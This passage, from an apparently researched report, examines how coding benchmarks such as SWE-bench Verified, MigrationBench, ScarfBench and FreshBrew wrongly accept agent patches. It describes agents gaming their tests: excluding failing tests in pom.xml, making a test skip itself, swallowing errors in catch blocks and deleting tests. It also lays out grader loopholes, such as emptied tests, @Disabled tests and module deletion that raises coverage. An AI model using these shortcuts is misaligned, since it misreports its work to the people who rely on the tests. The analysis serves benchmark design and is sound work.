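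The patch has a worse fault that this test doesn't trigger. Given the rows (1, 2), (2, missing), (missing, 6) and (4, 8), each column has three values left after the missing ones are dropped, so the patch raises no error. It then fits the curve to the pairs (1, 2), (2, 6) and (4, 8), although no row contains 2 and 6 together, and the user gets a wrong curve without any warning.

UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and the tests UTBoost added showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, it found inadequate tests in 23 tasks, where 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages exclude tasks where UTBoost found no gap, so they are a poor guide to how often passing patches are wrong in general.

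The log reader was almost as large a source of error on Verified as the tests. SWE-bench extracts each test's name and result from the log with a short set of text patterns, but Django sometspreads a test's entry over two lines. In one task, the log reader had recorded the description on the second line, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a regression test. Yu and colleagues found errors like this in the stored test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting them turned 79 passes into failures. The new tests did the same for 92 patches, two of which were also among the 79, so 169 patches were relabelled in total. As with GenProg's graders, part of the problem was in how the results of existing tests were recorded.

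The corrections changed 11 of the 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite. Before the corrections, Amazon's Q Developer agent led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Afterward, both scored 53.6%.

### Comparing each patch with the reference patch

Anyone can get expected results for extra benchmark tests by running the reference patch on any input. *Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same input and looks for a difference.

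Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, to do this for the 877 patches from the three agents. It records which functions lead to the changed code when the developers' tests run, and selects at most ten that those tests call directly. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini, a small language model, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It keeps a test only if 20 runs on each version confirm the difference.

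The comparison flagged the 260 patches, 29.6% of the total, for which PatchDiff found such a test. In sympy-22714, the algebra library SymPy failed to create the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off, giving an error that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. The CodeStory agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test uses a point that does have an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch rejects but CodeStory's patch accepts. GenProg's patches had often worked the same way, by disabling the code that produced the error.

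Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 77 of the 260 patches against their issues to find out how many of the differences were errors. They found 22 definitely wrong and 4 definitely right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. A typical undecided case is matplotlib-25311, where saving a figure to a file caused a crash. After the agent's fix, a reloaded figure no longer has its drawing surface attached, while the reference patch keeps it available. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the drawing surface.

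Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something unrelated to the issue, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 contained harmful extra changes and 2 had plain coding errors. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of them.

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the sample and added 23 patches that only the developers' tests had caught. They estimated that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the three agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from issues that don't specify what the program should do, which extra tests can't resolve.

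### Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified in 2026

Two projects in 2026 looked for gaps in the tests more systematically. Yu, also the first author of UTBoost, and colleagues built SWE-ABS, the strengthened suite that cut the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue and the reference patch, then adds tests for related lines that no test has run. Finally, it writes flawed versions of the reference patch, called *mutants*, and adds a test to catch each one that still passes.

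The first set of tests alone exposed at least one wrong patch that had passed in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more lines raised the number of tasks only to 198, while the mutants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result it affects.

SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents. Twenty-five of these were for django-10973, a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The added test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number. The reference patch converts it to text, but the 25 patches don't. Whether that makes them wrong is debatable, since the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords.

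The generated tests were sometimes too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which a new test required some peculiarity of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before computing the final results. Without those 53 tasks, the suite rejects 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Yu's team gives 53 out of 500 as its false-rejection rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks and doesn't show how many valid patches the tests would reject.

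Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, took more precautions against this. Their tool, PROBE, also makes flawed variants of the reference patch, partly with fixed rules such as turning `>` into `>=`. In 77% of the Verified tasks, at least one variant passed all the original tests. PROBE then generates tests to catch these variants. It keeps a test only if one of these variants fails it and the reference patch passes it, even when rewritten in ways that don't change its behaviour.

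This left 1,014 new tests in 211 tasks. The scores of the ten best agents fell by between 4.2% and 9.0%. One of the patches the new tests caught was for django-11276, a task that changes how Django's `escape` function writes special characters. Another function, `urlize`, reads that output and turns addresses into links. The agent Trae updated `escape` but not `urlize`, which was still written for the old format. The original test checked only `escape`, while the new one checks the link produced after the text passes through both functions.

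PROBE and SWE-ABS both rely on the reference patch. Generating good tests is harder without it, and the usual measure of success understates the difficulty. Wu and colleagues review SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that judges generated tests against 82,579 other patches for 619 tasks. The best configuration produced tests that failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch in 59.3% of tasks. In only 9.2% did the tests also accept every sampled patch labeled correct and reject every one labeled incorrect. The labels come from the original benchmarks' graders, so they contain those graders' mistakes. Even so, the gap shows that a test that fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch may not reliably tell good patches from bad ones.

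### Why the estimates range from 1% to 22%

On SWE-bench Verified alone, the studies give very different shares of wrong patches among those that passed.

| Study | Passing patches | What counts as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, as rerun by Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | fails an added test | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, developers' tests | 877 from three agents | fails any developer test | 7.8% |
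| Wang and colleagues, with PatchDiff | the same 877 | also includes errors that reviewers were sure of | 11.0% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS, by Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | fails an added test | 19.8% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 from one agent | reviewers judge it incorrect or incomplete | 22.3% |

The lowest and second-highest figures come from the same patches, so differences between agents can't explain why the figures differ. UTBoost's tests exposed wrong passes in 10 tasks of that sample, while SWE-ABS's tests exposed them in 251. UTBoost used an older model and didn't search for specific gaps, so its 1.0% mostly reflects how few faults its tests could find.

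The gap between 11.0% and 19.8% probably has more to do with how each team handled doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues counted a patch that differed from the reference patch as wrong only if the issue or the program's existing behaviour showed that it was. SWE-ABS generates tests whose expected results come from the reference patch, reviews them for excessive strictness, and rejects any patch that fails one. Wang and colleagues would probably have left some of those rejected patches undecided. The 29.6% that Li and colleagues cite as the share of incorrect patches is the share that behaved differently from the reference patch, whether or not they were wrong.

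The 7.8% figure is the most reliable of these, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and anyone can rerun them. It is probably too low, though, since it excludes the faults that only PatchDiff found. For the agents of late 2024, a cautious estimate is that about one in ten passing patches was wrong. For the larger group that SWE-ABS tested, one in five is plausible if the tests SWE-ABS generated are mostly fair.

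All these figures are shares of passes and must be converted to give false-acceptance rates, the share of wrong attempts that the grader passes. The three agents in Wang and colleagues' study made 1,500 attempts. If 11.0% of their 877 passes were wrong and the grader rejected no correct work, about 720 attempts were wrong and the grader passed 96 of them, or 13%. The same calculation gave 44% for the top agent under SWE-ABS.

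## Build checks and unchanged test lists in Java migration, 2025

SWE-bench could take target tests and reference patches from merged pull requests because a typical bug fix is one self-contained change. Migrating a whole project to a newer version of its language rarely happens in a single change. The tests already pass at the start, and the developers may have spread the migration over months of other work or never migrated at all. *MigrationBench*, which Amazon researchers published in May 2025, therefore judges migrations from Java 8 to Java 17 by five requirements that need no reference patch.

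### Judging a migration without a reference patch

The benchmark's projects all use Maven, a tool that fetches a project's libraries, compiles its code and runs its tests, as specified in its `pom.xml` files. For each project, the researchers used the last version in its history that built and passed its tests under Java 8 as the starting point. This gave them 5,102 projects with tests. They report most of their results on a harder subset of 300, which favours large projects.

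Let *f*(*R*, *L*, *v*) be true if repository *R* passes the checks *v* under Java version *L*. The original repository *R*₀ satisfies *f*(*R*₀, Java 8, *v*), and the agent has to find a changed repository *R*₁ that satisfies *f*(*R*₁, Java 17, *v*). Many different repositories can satisfy this condition, and larger projects need more changes, so one developer's version would be a poor standard for judging the agent's result, even if such a version existed.

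The benchmark uses the project's own tests as an approximate check that the program's behavior hasn't changed. The tests' expected results held under Java 8 and should still hold after the migration.

A migration grader can't just restore the original test files, as SWE-bench's grader does, because the tests may need changes to run with Java 17 or newer libraries. So the agent must be allowed to edit the tests used to grade it, and two of the five requirements limit how it can change them.

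| Requirement | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| r1: the command `mvn clean verify` succeeds | submitting code that doesn't build or fails its tests | deleting the failing tests |
| r2: compiled classes carry major version 61 | leaving the project on Java 8 | changing the version number but keeping old libraries |
| r3: the test classes and `@Test` methods are the same as before | deleting or renaming tests | emptying a test |
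| r4: the number of test cases does not fall | telling Maven to ignore the tests | probably, marking tests as skipped |
| r5: libraries are at their latest major versions | keeping outdated libraries | keeping a library that has moved to a new name |

A *minimal migration* meets r1 to r4, and a *maximal migration* meets all five.

### The build and the class version

The command in r1 first deletes previously compiled files so that the build can't succeed by reusing them. It then compiles the code, runs the unit tests, packages the application and runs any integration tests, which check several parts of the program together. But the agent can edit `pom.xml`, the file that configures Maven. Maven's `testFailureIgnore` setting lets a build succeed even when tests fail, so a grader that looked only at the command's exit code would miss the failures.

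A project can pass r1 on a machine with Java 17 without having moved to Java 17, because the Java 17 compiler can still produce class files for Java 8, and Java 17 can run them. The r2 check reads the major version number in each compiled class file, which is 52 for Java 8 and 61 for Java 17.

The benchmark's instructions, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, show that an unchanged project can pass or fail depending on this number. The user installs Java 17 and runs the grader on a small project called java-xid with the required version set to 52, and the project passes unchanged. With the usual setting of 61, an empty patch fails. Of the four requirements for a minimal migration, r2 comes closest to a target test, because an untouched Java 8 project always fails it.

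The change that satisfies r2 is often just a new version number in `pom.xml`. If the code then builds and behaves as before, the migration is legitimate, though the project gains little from it.

### The list of tests and the number of tests

For r3, the grader parses the test files into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and compares the names of the test classes and of the methods marked `@Test`. It doesn't compare what the methods do. Here is a Java version of one of the web shop's tests, before and after a dishonest edit:

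```java
// before
@Test
public void largeOrderShipsFree() {
    assertEquals(0, shippingFee(80));
}

// after
@Test
public void largeOrderShipsFree() {
}
```

The empty test has the same name, Maven still runs and counts it, and it always passes, so it satisfies r1, r3 and r4. Comparing the test bodies as well would catch this, but it would also reject legitimate edits, such as replacing a call that a newer test library no longer supports.

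In some projects, r3 may have nothing to compare. It reads the files in "the dedicated src/test directory". The Hugging Face page that hosts the dataset, *migration bench java full*, uses nearly the same phrase for its count of test files. It lists zero test files for Adobe's aem-core-cif-components, which has 22 modules and 779 test cases. Projects like this usually keep a separate `src/test` folder in each module, so the count seems to cover only the top-level folder. If r3 also reads only that folder, it compares two empty lists and always passes. This could affect many projects in the 300-project subset, where the average is 6.6 modules per project.

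r4 is meant to catch an agent that leaves the tests in place but edits `pom.xml` so that Maven no longer runs them. Neither version of the MigrationBench paper specifies whether skipped tests count. According to Hugging Face's page, the dataset's figures come from a line in Maven's output such as `Tests run: 1, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0`. Maven normally includes skipped tests in the first number. For example, Apache Maven's *Surefire Report* web page for a run of Maven's own tests lists 347 tests, including 2 skipped, and a success rate of 99.4% (345 out of 347). Unless the grader subtracts skipped tests, an agent can mark a failing test with `@Disabled` and still satisfy both r4 and r3, since the test's name hasn't changed.

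Tests can also stop running without any dishonesty. Moderne, a company that makes migration tools, gives the example of a test marked `@EnabledOnJre(JRE.JAVA_8)`, which runs only on Java 8. After a migration to Java 17, Maven skips the test, so the behavior it covered goes unchecked.

The dataset has no usable test count for some projects. It records −1 or −2 when the expected lines are missing from Maven's output. For example, stream-lib has 29 test files but a count of −2. If the grader uses that value as its baseline, r4 can never fail. Hugging Face's *migration bench java selected* shows that the 300-project subset also contains such values.

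The papers don't measure how often agents take any of these shortcuts. Their frequency matters more if the criterion also serves as a reward, and Amazon Science's *MigrationBench* page mentions a toolkit that includes the benchmark as an example for training agents.

### The library versions

Developers often upgrade Java so they can use newer libraries. For example, Spring Boot, a widely used framework for web applications, has required at least Java 17 since version 3.0. The grader checks r5 against a list of the 240 libraries that occur most often in the 300 projects, with the latest stable version of each as of November 2024.

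Although version 33 of Google's Guava library was already out, the list gives 23.0 as the latest, perhaps because later version numbers have a suffix such as `-jre`. The list also accepts version 4.0.1 of `javax.servlet-api`, whose successors appear under the name `jakarta.servlet-api`. A project can satisfy r5 with either of these and still depend on code that is years old.

In a later version of the *MigrationBench* paper (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the grader uses Maven to find which version of each library the project actually uses. Reading `pom.xml` alone can be misleading because one library can bring in another that isn't listed there.

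### Scores for minimal and maximal migration

In the 2025 experiments, a program called SD-Feedback passed build and test errors to a language model one at a time and applied the model's fixes, with up to 80 model calls per project. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it completed a minimal migration for 62.33% of the 300 projects and a maximal migration for 27.33%.

Liu and colleagues report that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one agent reached 71.67% on minimal migration and a different one reached 53.33% on maximal migration. The first agent could run commands and edit files, and was told to make `mvn clean verify` pass under Java 17. It achieved a maximal migration on only 15.33% of projects. That rose to 45.67% when the researchers added a sentence asking it to update all the libraries, and to 53.33% when they also gave it a tool for looking up current versions. Much of the original shortfall therefore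 arose because the agent hadn't been asked to update the libraries. Liu and colleagues didn't test the improved agents on minimal migration.

The two papers' scores are also hard to compare. Both include OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rewriting rules without a language model. On the 300-project subset, its minimal score fell from 24.33% in the 2025 paper to 16.33% in the 2026 paper, and its maximal score fell from 7.33% to 2.00%. The tool, the grader or the environment must have changed. If the grader became stricter, the agents improved by more than the rise from 62.33% to 71.67% suggests.

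### What a compile check shows on its own

Both papers also use a weaker criterion, which replaces `mvn clean verify` with `mvn clean compile` and drops r3 and r4. It still requires class version 61.

| Criterion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles for Java 17 | 91.00% | 97.67% |
| Minimal migration | 62.33% | 71.67% |

About 273 projects compiled in 2025, and about 187 met the full minimal criterion. In 2026 the numbers were about 293 and 215. Going by these totals, between a quarter and a third of the projects that compile would fail the full criterion. Some of those failures come from tests that still need work rather than errors in the program, because `mvn clean compile` doesn't compile the test files. In the 2025 experiment, SD-Feedback also worked only on compilation errors when the target was compilation alone, so the two scores come from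 different sets of patches.

Compilation catches a large share of migration breakage. In the dust project, the compiler reported that a class lacked the method `releaseInstance`, which a newer version of a library requires. The type checker can prove that the method exists and accepts the right types of values, but it can't determine what the method should do, so an empty method would pass.

Another of the 2025 paper's examples, xmpp-light, has no tests at all. Its login settings no longer compiled after an upgrade of Spring Boot, and SD-Feedback rewrote them. The new code includes these lines:

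```java
.authorizeHttpRequests(requests -> requests
    .requestMatchers("/login").permitAll()
    .anyRequest().authenticated()
)
```

The migrated code requires users to sign in before they can see any page except the login page. The published extract of the old code contains no such rule. The old application may have enforced it somewhere else, or the migration may have blocked visitors from pages that used to be public, but the code compiles either way.

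Some errors appear only when the program runs. Java 17 blocks access to parts of its own internals that Java 8 left open. A program can reach those parts by *reflection*, looking up a class or method by its name at run time. The compiler doesn't check the name because it is only a string, so the code compiles under both versions but crashes when run under Java 17.

Adding tests helps only with the code they run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if no test reaches a line, `mvn clean verify` checks only that the line compiles.

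### ScarfBench: compile, deploy, then test

*SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) measures how many migrated applications fail after they compile. Its tasks are harder than a change of Java version because the agent has to move an application between Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus, three frameworks that organize a Java program in different ways. Of the benchmark's 34 applications, 29 are small and focus on a single layer, such as storing data, and five are complete systems, such as an online stock brokerage. Each can move in six directions, which makes 204 tasks.

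The grader works in three stages.

1. It builds the migrated application. If this fails, the task scores zero.
2. It starts the application in a container, an isolated environment with its own software. If the application doesn't report that it is ready in time, the task scores zero.
3. It runs tests that use the application from outside, by requesting web pages, checking the responses and confirming that it saved its data. The score is the share of these tests that pass, and only a full score counts as a successful migration.

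The deployment stage catches faults like the following one. A Java class asks for a database configuration by name, and an XML file defines it:

```java
@PersistenceContext(unitName = "shop")
```

```xml
<persistence-unit name="store">
```

The compiler doesn't compare the two names, so the program builds and then fails when it looks for a configuration called "shop". Pavuluri and colleagues mention that moving from Spring to Jakarta EE introduces unchecked links of this kind.

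Testing from outside also means the agent never has to edit the tests. Unit tests depend on a program's internal classes, which change with the framework, so they would have to be migrated too. ScarfBench's 1,331 tests mostly depend on behaviour that a user could observe, and the agents don't see the tests. Experts wrote a version of each application in all three frameworks, and each version had to pass its tests before the application entered the benchmark. This is a good safeguard against rejecting correct migrations, because a test that relied on a peculiarity of one version would probably have failed on another.

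These are the results for agents that received written guidance on each pair of frameworks.

| Agent and model | Complete systems: compile | Deploy | Tests passed | Small applications: compile | Deploy | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 87% | 40% | 12% | 93% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 7% | 0% | 87% | 61% | 15% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 2% | 79% | 52% | 14% |
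| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 57% | 7% | 0% | 72% | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5-397B | 50% | 10% | 3% | 74% | 36% | 11% |

The "tests passed" columns give the share of individual tests that passed, which is higher than the share of migrations that succeeded. Only one of the 204 tasks produced an application that passed all its tests.

Claude Code's compile rates of 87% for the complete systems and 93% for the small applications look wrong, because they average 63% and 69% in the paper's breakdown by migration direction. Its deployment rates match the breakdown. With either set of numbers, the share of migrations that work is much lower than the share that compile.

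A higher compile rate didn't always bring better behaviour. On the small applications, the written guidance raised Claude Code's compile rate from 47% to 93%, or to 69% by the breakdown, but the share of tests passed fell from 12% to 7%. Gemini CLI's and OpenCode's migrations of the five complete systems from Quarkus to Spring all compiled, but Gemini CLI's passed only 1% of the tests and OpenCode's passed none.

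Some failures at the last stage may not reflect wrong behaviour. Pavuluri and colleagues attributed between 33% and 62% of each agent's test-stage failures on the small applications to network or infrastructure problems, which could include faults in the test environment as well as in the migrated program. They also ran each agent only once per task in each condition. Still, the deployment results show that many programs that compile can't start.

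Writing three versions of every application by hand limits how large such a benchmark can be. MigrationBench has 150 times as many projects because it relies on their existing tests, but the median project has only two test cases. FreshBrew, another Java migration benchmark from 2025, has just 228 projects and puts more emphasis on test coverage.

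## Test coverage as a guard against deleted tests, 2025

MigrationBench's grader compares the names and number of a project's tests before and after a migration. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much of the program the tests still run. Agents in this benchmark also start with Java 8 projects, which they move to Java 17 and, in a separate set of runs, to Java 21.

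*Line coverage* is the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. In the web shop, the body of `shipping_fee` has three lines, and only `test_large_order` reaches `return 0`. If an agent deletes that test, the remaining tests run only two of the three lines.

A FreshBrew migration has to meet three conditions.

1. The project compiles with the new Java version (`mvn compile`).
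2. All the original tests pass without modification (`mvn verify`).
3. Line coverage across all the project's modules falls by no more than 5 percentage points from its level under Java 8.

The third condition is meant to catch *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score without doing the intended work. An agent may delete a test it can't make pass under Java 17, or a module it can't repair. Agents also delete tests in everyday work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examines Java pull requests in which an agent changed the tests without improving coverage of its own code. In those where the existing tests didn't already cover every changed line, the agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Some of the deleted tests may have been obsolete.

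### Choosing 228 well-tested projects

A project whose tests run only 4% of its lines could lose every test and still meet FreshBrew's third condition, which concerns coverage, so May and colleagues accepted only projects with at least 50% coverage.

They began with the 30,000 most-starred Java Maven projects on GitHub. Of these, 6,554 built and passed their tests under Java 8. The team dropped every project that also built under Java 17, which left 1,746. They could calculate coverage for 1,214 of those, and 284 reached 50%. Of these, 228 had permissive licences.

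FreshBrew drops projects that already build under Java 17, so an agent can't pass by changing nothing. Other migration graders can miss a skipped migration. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), for example, counts runs in which the agent passed every fixed check without migrating the repository. FreshBrew's filter is still weaker than MigrationBench's check of the class-file version, because an agent can meet all three of FreshBrew's conditions and still produce Java 8 class files.

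The 284 projects with enough coverage were 16% of the 1,746 that needed real migration work. Most projects would need more tests before this criterion could be used on them, and Python projects may need even more. Dipongkor and colleagues found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added in merged Java pull requests, compared with 27.0% for Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the added lines.

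### Where the 5-point threshold came from

A migration can lower coverage even if the agent deletes no tests. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines and its tests run 7,000 of them. If an agent adds 800 lines of compatibility code that no test reaches, coverage falls from 70% to 64.8%, and the migration fails the coverage check even if the new code works.

To decide how large a drop in coverage to tolerate, May and colleagues examined 50 migration attempts and labelled each as legitimate refactoring or reward hacking. Coverage fell by less than 2.5% in the legitimate attempts. The drops varied more among the hacks, and every drop above 5% came from a hack. But many hacks also had drops below 5%, where coverage alone couldn't distinguish them from legitimate refactoring.

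In this sample, a threshold of 3 points would have caught more hacks without rejecting any legitimate attempt. May and colleagues preferred a wider margin because a strict rule could penalize valid changes. Fifty attempts are also too few to show that false rejections are rare. Even if all 50 had been legitimate, seeing no drop above 5 points would be compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to about 6%. The uncertainty is larger because some of the 50 were hacks, and the paper doesn't report how many.

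*Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for a low threshold. Models rewrote the tests of Python projects for a different testing framework, and coverage stayed the same in every successful case. But that task changes only the tests, whereas a Java migration may also change much of the program.

### How many migrations survive each condition

Each agent had one attempt per project, with up to 100 steps. It could read and write files, search the web and run Maven. These are the results for Java 17. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

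| Model or tool | Compiles | Tests also pass | Coverage also holds | Share of test-passing runs that fail on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25% |
| Arcee Coder-Large | 51.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 59.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 12% |
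| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% | 22% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Far more migrations failed the tests than failed the coverage condition. The rule-based tool OpenRewrite got about 124 projects to compile, but only 16 of them passed their tests. May and colleagues point out that its makers intended it to save developers time, not to finish a migration alone.

OpenRewrite is also a useful comparison for the coverage condition, because it applies fixed rules and would not remove a test just because it fails. All 16 of its migrations that passed the tests also met the coverage condition, but the sample is small and these were probably easy projects.

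About 25 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 144 test-passing migrations failed the coverage condition. Adding the condition also moved GPT-4o ahead of o3-mini, which had beaten it on tests alone.

The effect was larger for DeepSeek-V3 on Java 21. Its migrations passed the tests 21.7% of the time on Java 21 and 13.7% on Java 17, which would suggest that the longer upgrade was easier. Adding the coverage condition lowered these scores to 12.4% and 10.7%, and single runs can easily differ by that much.

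Migrations that failed on coverage were not necessarily hacks. For Java 17 alone, the condition removed about 120 runs across all the agents tested, and the audit covered only 50 attempts. An agent may have added untested code, as in the example above. The measurement may also have failed, since May and colleagues couldn't calculate coverage for 532 of the 1,746 projects even before an agent had changed them. They don't explain how the grader treats a migrated project when JaCoCo, the tool that records which lines run, gives no result. The successes also still include hacks that lowered coverage by less than 5 points.

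*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a case in which a drop in coverage was ambiguous. An agent removed 125 tests while cutting the interpreter for the Wren programming language down to a smaller set of features, and coverage fell by 11.13%. The agent argued that the uncovered code was legitimate infrastructure. Its human supervisor disagreed, and thought the agent had either removed tests for features that were supposed to stay or left behind code for features that were supposed to go. Only the first explanation would mean that tests were wrongly deleted, since the second is unfinished work. The supervisor had the agent restore all 125 tests, check each removal again and redo the simplification.

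All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. A later abstract by May, Misra and colleagues (2026) gives 56.5% instead of 52.3% for one of the same models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without explaining the change. Newer models' scores come from other criteria, such as MigrationBench's, or from other tasks. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which tests rewriting programs in another language, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in October 2026 with 69.83%.

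### Three migrations that passed their tests

May and colleagues describe three cases from the Java 17 runs. In each, Maven reported success.

Two tests in the project DaisyDiff failed under Java 17. Gemini 2.5 Flash left both tests in their files and told Maven not to run them, by adding an exclusion to `pom.xml`. For a test of the web shop's invoices, such an exclusion would look like this:

```xml
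<excludes>
    <exclude>**/InvoiceTest.java</exclude>
</excludes>
```

The second case, ddd-leaven-v2, is a sample business application built on Spring. Spring creates a program's components and connects them to each other. After o3-mini had upgraded the libraries, Spring could no longer find the component that tracks the shipment of orders. This caused an error during a test, but the part of the application that delivers events caught the error, roughly as follows:

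```java
try {
    shipmentTracker.handle(event);
} catch (Exception e) {
    log.error("Could not handle event", e);
}
```

o3-mini fixed all the compilation errors and accepted the result, but the lines that should have tracked the shipment no longer ran. The error went into the log, and the test passed because it never checked whether the tracking had happened. Apart from the log entry, the fall in coverage was the only sign of the fault. May and colleagues class this as reward hacking, though the agent may simply have overlooked the log.

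In native-lib-loader, a test relied on a detail of Java 8. It assumed that the class loader, the part of Java that finds and loads a program's classes, had the type `URLClassLoader`, and it used reflection to call one of that type's protected methods. Java's specification had never promised this, and it stopped being true in Java 9. GPT-4.1 could have rewritten the test. It put the failing call inside a condition and made the test skip itself on newer versions of Java, with an effect like this:

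```java
if (!(loader instanceof URLClassLoader)) {
    return;
}
```

The table below shows how the cases should fare under the two criteria as worded. It omits MigrationBench's r2 because a class version of 61 is compatible with all three cases.

| Condition | Tests excluded in `pom.xml` | Error caught and logged | Test that skips itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MigrationBench r1: `mvn clean verify` succeeds | pass | pass | pass |
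| MigrationBench r3: same test names | pass | pass | pass |
| MigrationBench r4: no fewer test cases | **fail** | pass | probably pass |
| FreshBrew: compiles | pass | pass | pass |
| FreshBrew: `mvn verify` succeeds | pass | pass | pass |
| FreshBrew: all original tests pass unmodified, read literally | **fail** | pass | **fail** |
| FreshBrew: coverage | fail if the drop exceeds 5 points | fail if the drop exceeds 5 points | fail if the drop exceeds 5 points |

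The test count catches the excluded tests however little code they cover, unless the agent adds enough new tests to restore the count. The coverage condition may miss them, since two tests out of many can easily account for less than 5 points of coverage, and May and colleagues don't report the size of the drop. Only the coverage condition can catch the missing shipment tracker, because every test is still there and still passes. The self-skipping test probably gets past the count, since Maven counts a test that returns early and normally also counts one marked as skipped.

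May and colleagues write that MigrationBench lacks the safeguards needed against reward hacking, while *MigrationBench* describes FreshBrew's evaluation as less comprehensive. On these cases, each criterion catches problems the other misses. A grader could apply both with little extra work, because a single test run can supply the test count and the coverage.

### Are the original tests really unmodified?

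If FreshBrew's second condition were applied as written, it would reject the self-skipping test even without the coverage check. But the only check FreshBrew names for this condition is the command `mvn verify`, which runs whatever tests the agent has left in the project. FreshBrew doesn't mention comparing those tests with the originals or restoring the originals, and in the native-lib-loader case the build passed with an edited test.

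The agents' instructions don't forbid edits either. They forbid deleting tests or commenting them out, and they say that a successful Maven run "is how we are going to evaluate your success". They don't mention coverage. Excluding a test in `pom.xml` or making it skip itself violates the purpose of these instructions but arguably not their wording.

A strict ban on edits would also cause false rejections. The native-lib-loader test can't work under Java 17 as its developers wrote it, and May and colleagues themselves criticize GPT-4.1 for not adapting it. So "unmodified" is probably best read as a statement of intent, enforced mainly by the coverage condition.

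### Deleting a module can raise coverage

May and colleagues argue that deleting a module would lower measured coverage, but this is true only if the tests cover the module better than the rest of the project. In the project with 7,000 of its 10,000 lines covered, deleting a module in which the tests run 500 of 1,000 lines would leave 6,500 of 9,000 lines covered, raising coverage from 70% to 72.2%.

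In general, let *c* be the project's coverage, *m* the module's coverage and *s* the module's share of all lines. Deleting the module lowers coverage by

*s*(*m* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)

which is negative, meaning a rise, whenever *m* is less than *c*. Even a fully tested module can disappear if it is small enough.

| Lines covered before | What the agent deletes | Lines covered after | Coverage condition |
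|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 of 10,000 (70%) | a module with 500 of 1,000 lines covered | 6,500 of 9,000 (72.2%) | pass |
| 7,000 of 10,000 (70%) | a module with all 1,400 lines covered | 5,600 of 8,600 (65.1%) | pass |
| 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) | a module with all 4,900 lines covered | 4,600 of 5,100 (90.2%) | pass |
| 7,000 of 10,000 (70%) | only the tests, for 500 lines that no other test runs | 6,500 of 10,000 (65%) | pass |
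| 7,000 of 10,000 (70%) | only the tests, for 600 lines that no other test runs | 6,400 of 10,000 (64%) | fail |

The third row is the most worrying. The agent can delete nearly half of a very well-tested project and still meet the coverage condition, because the remaining code is also well tested. The condition works better when an agent deletes tests but keeps the code, since the total number of lines then stays the same.

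Compilation catches a deleted module only if other code still uses it. `mvn verify` doesn't help, because Maven runs only the tests that remain. MigrationBench's r4 would catch the deletion, because removing the module's tests lowers the test count. r3 would also catch it if it reads that module's test folder, as would FreshBrew's second condition if the grader checked that every original test had run. The grader could also compare the number of covered lines, which falls from 7,000 to 6,500 in the first row, although legitimate refactoring can shorten a program too.

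Error handling is especially easy to remove unnoticed. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests never ran 86% of the lines agents had added inside Java try-catch blocks, or 81% of those inside Python try-except blocks. The Java figure rests on only 43 lines. If older error-handling code is similarly untested, an agent that deletes it will usually raise the project's coverage.

### Running a line without checking its result

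Coverage shows that a line ran during the tests, and a line can run without any test checking what it did. Here is the Java test of the shop's free shipping again, with its assertion removed:

```java
@Test
public void largeOrderShipsFree() {
    shippingFee(80);
}
```

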